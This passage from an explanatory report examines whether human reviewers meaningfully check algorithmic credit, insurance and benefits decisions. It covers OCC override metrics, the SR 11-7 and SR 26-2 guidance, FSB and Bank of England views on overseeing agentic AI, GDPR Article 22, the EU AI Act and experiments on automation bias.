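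Unlike the five cases, WISeR has a comparison group. In October 2026, Neprash and Barnett published a study in JAMA that compared the six states with others over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises the results in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to the other states and the other targeted services by about 20%, while untargeted services did not change significantly. He adds that the data include patients outside Medicare. If the pilot didn't affect those patients, the fall among people it covered was larger.

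CMS chose these services because they often do patients little good, so a 20% fall in their use may be what it wanted. But some of the fall could come from people who needed the treatment, whether a company refused it or their doctors stopped requesting it. Use would also fall in much the same way whether the clinicians considered each refusal or signed whatever the software proposed. To tell which they did, CMS would need to know how often they rejected a proposed refusal and whether they were right.

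### Deference by habit and by order

The detectives who acted on false face matches were free to investigate further, and some of Michigan's staff could probably have telephoned a claimant. This is habitual deference, in which reviewers could judge a case but do not. In other cases, managers set targets, withheld the reasons for a score or removed the review. The job then required deference, and even reviewers with excellent judgment could not use it.

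| System | What the checker could see | What stood in the way of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits model | The file, but no reasons for the score | A rule that turned small faults into full repayment |
| MiDAS | Usually there was no checker | Where staff were involved, the agency's own wage-averaging method |
| Wells Fargo's tool | A result with the wrong fee already in it | Nothing in the borrower's file pointed to the error |
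| PxDx | No patient records, according to former staff | Batch signing and monthly scorecards |
| nH Predict | The patient's condition and records | Reported targets, with discipline for missing them |

The Wells Fargo case fits neither description well. Managers are not known to have told anyone to ignore a mistake, but employees could not have found this one by looking more closely at the borrower.

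The earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile helps to explain why ordered deference is so hard to fix with better training. If a case manager risks losing her job by keeping a patient in care for five extra days, her gain from catching an error is negative. Checking isn't worthwhile for her however often the prediction is wrong, and training her to spot more errors would only give her more chances to get into trouble. Showing her the reasons behind the prediction wouldn't help either. She needs a different target, or at least permission to miss the current one when a patient is still too ill to go home.

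An organisation can find out which problem it has by privately asking reviewers what they would have decided. If their answers repeat the software's mistakes, they may have stopped looking for evidence against it, or never had any. If their answers are right but their signed decisions are wrong, something is stopping them from acting on what they know. STAT's sources at naviHealth seem to belong to the second group, since they complained that the technology was taking over their medical judgment when patients clearly still needed care. But staff who agreed with its predictions had little reason to talk to a reporter, so some may well have trusted it.

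Statistical predictions have done well against experts, so a company might reasonably conclude that its case managers are too generous or too inconsistent and hold them to the software's estimate. But it would need evidence that the software is more accurate than its staff on these particular decisions, and none of the five organisations has published such a comparison. Even with that evidence, the company would have no excuse for telling patients that a physician decided.

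## What bank supervisors and European law ask of human review

Several US states require health insurers to have a doctor make certain decisions, but US bank supervisors have no similar requirement for lenders. In its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, the OCC accepted that a bank might use a score as one factor among several or as the only one. It was more concerned with whether the model worked and how often staff departed from it. European law focuses on the applicant and on whether a person really took part in the decision.

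### Counting overrides

The OCC sorted overrides by reason. In a policy override, the officer applies a special rule management has set for some applications, such as not lending to anyone who went bankrupt in the past year. An informational override rests on facts the model doesn't have, such as large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override rests on a "gut feeling". Approving our courier because of the seasonal pattern in the bank statements would be an informational override.

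Officers who make policy overrides are following a different rule and may not be judging the applicant at all. A bank could therefore have a healthy-looking override rate even if its officers never judge an applicant themselves. The OCC told banks to track the volume of each type of override and measure how well the resulting decisions turned out, which would reveal this.

It also recommended two formulas:

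$$\text{high-side rate} = \frac{\text{declined despite a passing score}}{\text{all with a passing score}} \qquad \text{low-side rate} = \frac{\text{approved despite a failing score}}{\text{all with a failing score}}$$

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 700 pass and 300 fail. Officers decline 14 of the 700, a high-side rate of 2%, and approve 36 of the 300, a low-side rate of 12%. Companies that sold scorecards calculated these rates in various ways. With a different denominator, the same 36 loans are 3.6% of all applications or 5% of all approvals, so a bank that wanted to look disciplined could choose one of these lower figures.

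Banks could also keep overrides out of their counts by setting a middle band of scores in which an officer decides. Many banks counted an override only when the officer went against a score outside the band. The OCC called this inappropriate and told the banks to treat the top of the band as the cutoff. The following figures are invented.

| Score | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Above the band | 550 | 539 |
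| In the band | 200 | 120 |
| Below the band | 250 | 5 |

The low-side rate is 5 out of 250, or 2%, by the banks' method and 125 out of 450, or 28%, by the OCC's. The OCC's figure shows much better how many loans depend on an officer's judgment, but it also makes a bank look undisciplined for using officers as it planned to.

The OCC accepted that a reasonable override rate depends on the product and on how far a bank has moved from human judgment to automated decisions, but it still wanted each bank to set a maximum. It thought excessive overrides defeated the purpose of having a model, and banks were to phase out any overrides they could not show to be effective. It set no minimum, which is understandable given how well statistical rules had done against experts.

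Timing may also explain the attention to override counts. The OCC noted that a bank generally can't tell how creditworthy its new borrowers are for 18 to 24 months. The bank can therefore count its overrides every month long before it can judge whether they were sound.

However carefully officers read individual files, a bank also needs reports on the whole portfolio, which can reveal problems that no officer would notice. The OCC gave the example of a model in which applicants scoring 200 at first produce 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later only 30. The model still ranks applicants correctly, but the share of bad accounts at that score has risen from 1.6% to 3.2%. An officer who approved 200 applicants with that score would see about six accounts go bad instead of three, which could easily be bad luck. A bank that approved 20,000 would see about 645 instead of 328.

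### Discretion and discrimination

Fair-lending law gives supervisors another reason to be wary of overrides. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. The OCC reasoned that a bank that decides by score alone does not do this when it declines one of two applicants with different scores, because the two are not in the same position. If officers can override the score, they can make exceptions more often for some groups than for others.

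Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants score just below the cutoff, and officers approve 20 of the white applicants and five of the Black ones. OCC examiners would check whether any of the 95 declined Black applicants were as well qualified as the 20 approved white applicants. They could also compare Black applicants who were declined despite passing scores with similar white applicants who got loans. The bank would have to explain each decision, though it might have a sound reason for every one. If the bank had banned overrides, it would have declined all 200 applicants for scoring below the cutoff.

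This is a serious argument for limiting discretion, and the danger is real: Kentucky's judges overrode low scores more often for Black defendants. But limiting discretion protects applicants only from unequal treatment by officers. The model can also disadvantage a group through a factor that appears neutral, which lawyers call disparate impact. The 1997 bulletin covered both dangers. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, so they are now less likely to object when a bank follows a score with unequal effects than when its officers make unequal exceptions to it. That would encourage the wrong behaviour in a place like Allegheny County, where workers' overrides narrowed the racial gap.

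The OCC asked banks to decide who could override a score and in what circumstances, to give all applicants similar help, and to train and supervise staff. It also warned that discrimination could enter before scoring, when an employee describes an applicant's credit history subjectively. The OCC did not ask banks to ban overrides, and a ban would not solve that problem. German researchers, for example, found loan officers changing applicants' entries.

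### Challenging the model

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, which shaped how US banks managed models for the next 15 years. Its central idea was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. According to the guidance, this takes incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives if they did not build the model and their pay does not depend on it. They also need the technical skill to criticise it and enough authority to get others to act on their findings.

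Few loan officers would qualify, because an officer with a sales target has an interest in the result, usually doesn't know how the model weighs its inputs, and can't change the model. SR 11-7 acknowledged that employees who use a model can offer useful criticism, but warned that they are less likely to object when the output benefits them and tend to ignore parts of the model that don't affect their own results. They may also think a model is safe simply because it has been producing results the business likes.

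Effective challenge could have caught the wrong fee in Wells Fargo's mortgage tool, but it would have done much less to stop Cigna's doctors from signing refusals without opening patients' records. An independent team might have confirmed that nearly every diagnosis on Cigna's list was correct without changing how the doctors reviewed claims.

SR 11-7 treated overrides mainly as information about the model. Banks were to record the reasons for overrides and track their outcomes. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, often meant it needed revising or rebuilding. For example, if officers keep overriding the model to approve couriers because their income always recovers after winter, the bank should add seasonal income to the model. That would help every courier, not only those whose file reaches a careful officer.

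But some good overrides can't become part of a model. A letter proving that a bankruptcy belongs to somebody else is valuable because such mix-ups are rare and come in many forms. Officers who found these letters would consistently improve on the score even if the model were as good as anyone could make it. SR 11-7 said that such a pattern is "often" a sign of a faulty model, which allows for this exception. It did not suggest how a bank should keep officers looking for such letters.

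### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, still calls for effective challenge by people who have expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change.

The new guidance, SR 26-2, has no passage on overrides. It drops the three categories, the two formulas, the maximum rates and the advice to learn from successful overrides, as well as the warning about employees who don't question results that benefit them. It describes feedback from users only as a source of "business insights" and "constructive engagement". The guidance no longer tells banks to track overrides, but they can still do so, and it would be sensible to include overrides when comparing a model's output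 with what happened.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller ones may need it if they rely heavily on complex models. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following the guidance, but they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Under the guidance, simple arithmetic and software that applies fixed rules don't count as models unless they are based on statistical, economic or financial theory, so a program that refuses people loans by rule could fall outside it. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with several steps on its own) because they are new and changing quickly. It does cover a neural network that scores our courier from 0 to 1,000. But if a language model reads the courier's bank statements and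 writes a memo recommending refusal, the bank has to work out its own controls.

American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, argues that the OCC was right to remove rules that fitted language models badly but wrong to put nothing in their place. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they challenge these models. There is a precedent for guidance that banks can't safely ignore, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though it was labelled guidance.

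The agencies had also promised to ask the public for information on AI and model risk. On June 22, two months after the guidance came out, Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) still listed that request as something to watch for.

### An examiner's guide to "super intelligence"

The OCC filled part of the gap on its own with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a November 4 bulletin announcing a framework to help examiners assess how banks use AI, including in credit decisions and fraud detection. Following an executive order from that autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the term covers quite ordinary software. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest.

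The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks do not have to use it to assess themselves. But a bank that knows what examiners may ask will probably prepare answers.

The OCC's framework covers both humans in the loop and humans on the loop, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It describes the person on the loop as having both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. How closely people are involved may depend on what could go wrong, how independently the system acts, whether the bank can reverse the action, and how many cases there are.

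"Practical ability" is a useful addition because a reviewer with formal authority may have no time to use it. But the OCC also suggests that a bank may classify a system's risk partly by the degree of human oversight, and that riskier systems may deserve stronger controls. If a bank counts an officer who approves everything as a high degree of oversight, it could put the system in a lower risk tier and check it less. The bank would need evidence that the officer's review works before using it to justify a lower tier.

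The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a note states that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Readers can't tell from the note how much the person changed, and a loan officer's signature has the same problem.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use.

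### Is there an alarm for too few overrides?

The US documents seem not to address officers who never override a score. Those that dealt with overrides treated a high rate as a warning but set no lower limit, and effective challenge applies to the model rather than to each decision. An officer who never overrides adds nothing to an override report, and the 1997 bulletin and SR 11-7 included no warning about that.

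This reading is broadly right but slightly too simple. The OCC also wrote in 1997 that if a bank relies on human judgment as well as a score, managers should regularly confirm that both are valid. That covers an officer who always agrees with the score, because agreeing is also supposed to be a judgment. To follow this guidance, a bank would have had to test how its officers made decisions as well as how their overrides performed. However, the bulletin described in detail how to measure overrides but gave no method for testing agreement.

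A minimum override rate would not have been a good idea either, because officers could meet it with random overrides like Officer B's. A very low rate is a reason to investigate whether officers can recognise a wrong score.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in June 2026, describes meaningful oversight as requiring the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. To prevent automation bias, the report suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. It also suggests that institutions track overrides, look for patterns in them, and assess whether the people overseeing a system are doing it effectively.

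For AI agents, the FSB goes further and suggests investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which it calls rubber-stamping, as well as staff who override so often that the agent seems to be pursuing the wrong aims. This is the clearest warning about too few overrides in any of these documents. But it appears in a list of extra steps for generative and agentic AI, even though a loan officer can rubber-stamp a simple scorecard just as easily. The practices are also voluntary.

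The FSB's report gives the approval of health insurance claims as an example of a decision where accuracy matters more than speed, so a person might approve every one. A human check described this way can easily look adequate when it isn't, as at Cigna, where doctors also signed off on every refusal but did so in batches.

### Supervisors who doubt the reviewer

In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered human checks on individual generative AI outputs inadequate. They thought it more important that somebody remain accountable for the whole system.

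Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed human oversight of AI agents at a central banking conference in Portugal in June. According to Computer Weekly, she said that having a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated ways of governing agents and assigning accountability might be needed. She also said in the speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that the latest advances had surprised the Bank and that it should prepare for more surprises.

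Arithmetic supports her. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking them all would take 83 hours, or more than ten people working full time. One person working an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each action.

Shaping Tomorrow subtitles its account of these developments "Regulators Concede Oversight Cannot Scale to Agentic AI", which overstates part of the evidence. The account's strongest quotations, that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" and that agentic AI challenges the idea of a human in the loop, come from a summary of roundtables the Bank of England held with firms in February. The firms wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes instead. They may be right, but they would also save money if supervisors stopped expecting people to check decisions.

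Checking actions one at a time can also miss the danger that most concerns a central bank, which is firms failing together. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of its AI advisory group noted this can happen even when firms use different models, because they depend on the same things. Somebody approving transactions at one bank could not see that risk.

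These doubts apply much less to our courier's case. A loan officer who decides 20 applications a day has time to read bank statements, and the decision matters enough to justify the time. The officials were talking about systems that act thousands of times a day or produce long texts. Their argument does apply to a fraud score that ranks every application and to security alerts that analysts have seconds to read. For the applicant, an accountable executive is no substitute for a careful officer, because the executive will never see the file.

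The FSB published its final report in October. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that the FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. This makes approvals rarer and may make them more careful. But no person sees a case that doesn't set off a trigger, which brings back the omission errors that come with any triage. The June draft accepted that AI might have to do some of the monitoring, with people remaining accountable. However, the experiments with security code showed that an AI reviewer can also be misled by reassuring output from another program.

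### When a human decision counts as automated

In effect, European data protection law treats too few overrides as a warning sign. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

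Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign each decision. If the employee routinely applies the software's output and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The reviews that Cigna's former staff described would plainly fail this test.

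Courts have also examined whether the people who signed off on decisions actually made them. Uber blocked some drivers after its software flagged them for possible fraud, and argued that its employees had made the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees had played little more than a symbolic part, so Article 22 applied.

The most important ruling concerns credit scores. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells it to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it had never seen the calculation.

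The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The customer's rights therefore apply from the moment the agency produces the score, whatever the loan officer does afterwards.

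In Europe, if loan officers almost never lend to people with failing scores, that helps to show that the score made the decision. A US supervisor in 1997 would have concluded from the same fact that the bank was using its model with discipline.

However, the agreement rate is as weak as evidence of deference here as it is elsewhere, because careful officers using an accurate score will also refuse nearly everyone who scores low. The Court was less interested in how officers reasoned than in whether applicants could get an explanation from anyone, and the agreement rate is reasonable to consider for that purpose. The Court set no threshold, so although a lender that follows low scores in 99% of cases is surely covered, one that follows them in 70% can't be certain.

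Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated lending decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the customer explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards permits them. In the first two cases, the customer has the right to have a person intervene, to give their own side, and to contest the decision. A person then reviews a refusal only after it is made, and only if the customer asks. If European borrowers contest refusals as rarely as Cigna expected patients to appeal, a person will review about one refusal in 20.

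People need to know something about a score to contest it. In February 2025 the same court considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment found them a poor credit risk. It ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, though not necessarily to the algorithm. A reviewer with that explanation would also be better placed than the Dutch officials who received a risk score without reasons.

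### A duty to be aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

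Many of the systems in the earlier examples would count as high-risk. The Act lists software that evaluates people's creditworthiness, sets their credit scores, or is used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It also covers decisions on public benefits, such as those the Dutch tax authority made, and police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, such as VioGén. It doesn't list motor insurance, home insurance or credit to companies. The entry on credit exempts software for detecting financial fraud, although a fraud score can also prevent an honest applicant from getting a loan.

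None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems on this list. Until then, the GDPR is a European lender's main legal reason to make human review meaningful.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the duty falls mainly on the wrong party, the supplier. The supplier can change the screen an officer looks at, but the bank decides how many files the officer has to review and what happens to someone who overrides the score too often. Workload and fear of blame are at least as likely to cause deference as the software's design.

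Article 26 of the Act requires the organisation that uses the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A regulator could read "support" to include enough time for each case. But the Act doesn't mention sales targets, or penalties for disagreeing with the system like those reported at naviHealth.

Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether awareness is the right requirement. The laboratory evidence supports their doubt, since neither training in the automation experiments nor the warning to the bankers made a clear difference. A supplier could meet the duty with a paragraph in the manual and a warning on the screen, and officers might still accept wrong scores as often as before.

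The duty would be hard to enforce. To show that an officer followed a score out of automation bias, a regulator would need to know that the score was wrong, that the officer had evidence against it, and that the officer would otherwise have decided differently. A lender's files rarely contain any of this information. Regulators could more easily enforce a rule about results, such as one requiring lenders to show how often their reviewers catch wrong scores.

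The one concrete procedure in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows an exception for police if this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The check may achieve little if both people only compare the same two photographs, as several US detectives did.

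Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards that spell out the Act's requirements should refer to the current state of research on automation bias. The rules could then improve as the evidence does, without another change in the law. Standard-setters would also have to find out which changes to a reviewer's screen or routine reduce that bias.

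## Experiments on what reviewers see and when

A bank can change what officers see, or the order in which they work, without changing the model, their caseload or their bonus. It can hide the score until the officer has judged the file, explain the score, reduce it to a yes or no, or warn that it may be wrong. Researchers have tested each of these changes, though mostly on people recruited online.

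### The result to beat

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarises the analysis, the losses came in decision tasks, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating content. Adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better alone, but the combination tended to beat both when the person was better.

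This is discouraging for human review of risk scores, because statistical models have generally judged risk better than people. A new screen could help officers judge risk better than they would unaided and still leave the bank worse off than if it had followed the score.

The team has since used AI agents to find and read newer studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 results. It also slightly overstates the shortfall, because picking the better performer after seeing the results favours whichever one was lucky. The update covers generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are more relevant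 to credit scoring.

### Deciding before the score appears

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces forced pauses in AI tools to these routines. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such pauses on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. The three worked about equally well.

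| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | AI's suggestion after a forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The pauses more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people who had to pause still did far worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, and those who had to pause apparently rejected some good advice too. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that they were correct about 67% of the time when it was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion at once.

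Participants also found the versions with pauses more complex. They tended to do worse on cases the AI got wrong when using the designs they liked and trusted more, so a bank shouldn't choose a screen based on which one its officers prefer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes another drawback, that forced pauses give more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to people who don't.

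Later tests have been less encouraging. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues had 80 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When participants had to ask for its advice, they did so in 27% of cases and were no more accurate overall than when it appeared automatically, though they followed the advice more often when they had asked for it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forced pauses did not reduce a biased AI's influence on decisions about mental health emergencies. Judging before seeing the AI's advice had not protected the heartbeat listeners either.

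Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) ran the most relevant test for a lender as part of a larger experiment in *Calibrated Coarsening*. They asked 149 US loan specialists to decide on real past applications, and randomly varied whether the specialists saw the application or the AI's output first, and whether they had to give an estimate in between. Neither the order nor the estimate systematically changed their decisions. But the AI's output came first in only about 10% of cases, or roughly 600 decisions, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

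Judging first therefore has weak support as a way to improve decisions. It is more useful for measuring the score's influence.

### The courier's file, step by step

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual laboratory procedure. A person makes a prediction and rates their confidence, sees the AI's prediction, then decides and rates their confidence again. A bank could adapt this procedure for the courier who wants $15,000 for a van.

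| Step | What the officer sees | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | Application, credit report and bank statements, but no score | "Approve", an 88% chance of repayment, and the reason: income recovers every March |
| Reveal | Score of 612, cutoff of 620, "decline", and the main factor, a short work history | The time of the reveal, after which the officer can't edit the first judgment |
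| Comparison | Both judgments side by side | Whether the officer knows something the score lacks, or had missed something |
| Final decision | The whole file | "Approve" or "decline", a new estimate, and the reason |

The officer and the score disagree here. If the model has no input for seasonal income, the officer has a specific reason to keep their own assessment. If the officer now notices a missed payment last June, that is a reason to switch. The officer may also switch because the model is usually right. The bank should let officers give that reason honestly, because it will want to know how often they do.

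If the officer had also chosen to decline, the final decision would not show whether the officer relied on the score, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. The officer's estimates could still reveal some influence. Suppose the officer first gave the courier a 70% chance of repaying and lowered it to 50% after seeing the score. The decision is the same, but the officer is now less likely to listen if the courier complains. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* also sometimes changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

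A lender that wants its officers to catch wrong scores should make the form take as long to complete when they accept a score as when they reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but it also rejected fewer correct figures, so its accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others).

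### How the score can get in early

Reviewers can sometimes infer a hidden score from how a case reaches them. If a bank sends officers only applications scoring between 600 and 640, an officer who opens the courier's file already knows that the score is within 20 points of the cutoff. If it sends only failing applications, the officer knows that the recommendation is to decline. A fraud flag, a colleague's note or a place near the top of the queue can also hint at the score. The judgment an officer records before seeing the score is then partly a reaction to it, so the bank will underestimate the score's influence.

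Officers may also learn to predict the score, as the Colombian loan committees apparently did. An officer who expects to explain every disagreement in writing may then record a first judgment that matches the predicted score.

The officer's own answer can become an anchor too, so an officer who has just written "88%" may find it harder to accept a well-founded warning. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that people often discount advice far from their initial judgment, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first.

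People who judge a case before seeing the AI's verdict can still be misled by it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays alone and then saw an AI's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. These figures compare each person's accuracy before and after seeing the verdict, so they don't show whether seeing it immediately would have done more harm.

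### Explanations that are cheap to check

Kokje and colleagues cite studies in which explanations improved performance, had no effect, or increased reliance on wrong advice. An explanation should help an officer reject a score based on a bad reason, but people may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

Fluent written explanations don't seem to help reviewers much. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong predictions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on questions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 76% of the online participants'. When it gave only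 written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

The formula for when checking is worthwhile suggests that a useful explanation would lower the cost of a check. In the earlier example, a $4 check was worth the officer's time only if the model's error rate was above 4%. An explanation that cuts the cost to $1 lowers that threshold to 1%. "Five months in current work" can do this because the officer can compare it with the application in seconds, whereas checking "Weak overall credit profile" would mean rereading the whole file. *AI Watchdog* cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) that support this view. In them, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they made the advice easy enough to check.

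A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect, but a 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. The 2026 result compares people who had AI with people working alone. If the AI is better than the people using it, explanations that only make them follow it more often will produce that gain, even if they catch none of its errors.

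Explanations seem more useful in the field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, where loan evaluators who saw the main factors behind a recommendation made better decisions about when to override it. This may be because they could compare the factors with the applicant's file. But even a clear list of factors won't reveal an error in something it omits, such as the attorneys' fees in Wells Fargo's mortgage tool.

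### Showing how sure the model is

Officers could use their time better if they knew which scores were doubtful. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on house prices in which showing people the model's confidence helped them trust the model about the right amount. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that showing confidence levels helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong.

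Face matching is a counterexample. Kokje and colleagues describe three earlier studies that tested showing people a percentage for how similar two faces were. Two of the studies added it to the AI's verdict of "match" or "mismatch". The percentage did not make people less likely to accept wrong advice in any of the three. Buçinca and colleagues also found that a message about the AI's confidence, shown when the AI was unsure, worked no better than an explanation alone.

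A number can also seem more trustworthy than it is. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* makes this point about software that labels an essay "AI content: 87%". The figure looks precise, and a teacher may anchor on it before reading the essay.

A loan reviewer's screen could show either of two figures as "confidence". One is the applicant's estimated chance of default, say 20%. The other is the uncertainty in that estimate, for instance "between 10% and 35%, because few couriers were in the data". The range is a better reason to look closely at the courier's file. Neither figure would help an applicant whose credit report contains somebody else's bankruptcy, because the range can be narrow even when the data is wrong.

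### Less detail on purpose

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested a remedy they call calibrated coarsening, which gives loan specialists less information. The screen shows only whether the risk score is above or below a carefully chosen threshold.

Showing a vaguer message instead of the exact score can help people who give their own opinion too much weight. Suppose an officer thinks an applicant has a 30% chance of repaying, and the model, which has all the officer's information and uses it better, estimates 60%. An officer who averages the two gets 45% and declines. If the screen shows only "above 50", the officer has to guess the score. If the officer guesses 75, which might be the average of scores above 50, the combined estimate is about 53% and the officer approves. The vaguer message can also do harm. If the officer's estimate is 20% and the model's is 90%, the exact score leads to approval at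 55%, but "above 50" leads to refusal at about 48%. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how common each kind of case is.

In the experiment, the specialists made ten decisions with each kind of screen and earned 10 cents for each correct one.

| What the specialists saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 68% |
| Exact score from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
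| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

The line at 50 outperformed every other screen, and reviewers decided about 7% faster with it than with the exact score. The other two lines did no better than showing no score, so simplicity alone can't explain the benefit. According to the theory, the line should go roughly where someone who knew only the score would change their decision. In the experiment, that point was 50 because correct approvals and correct refusals earned equal rewards. For the van loan, which stops being profitable when the chance of default passes 15%, the line would be at an 85% chance of repayment.

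Even with the best screen, the specialists did much worse than the model, which would have been right 82% of the time. They had no relevant information that the model lacked, so deferring to it more was likely to help them. Coarsening is therefore a remedy for algorithm aversion, but it could make matters worse at a bank whose officers already accept too many wrong scores.

Showing reviewers only that an applicant's chance of repaying is "above 50" could also make good overrides harder, because it hides the difference between a 51% chance and a 95% chance. Fairly weak evidence can justify refusing an applicant at 51%, but not one at 95%.

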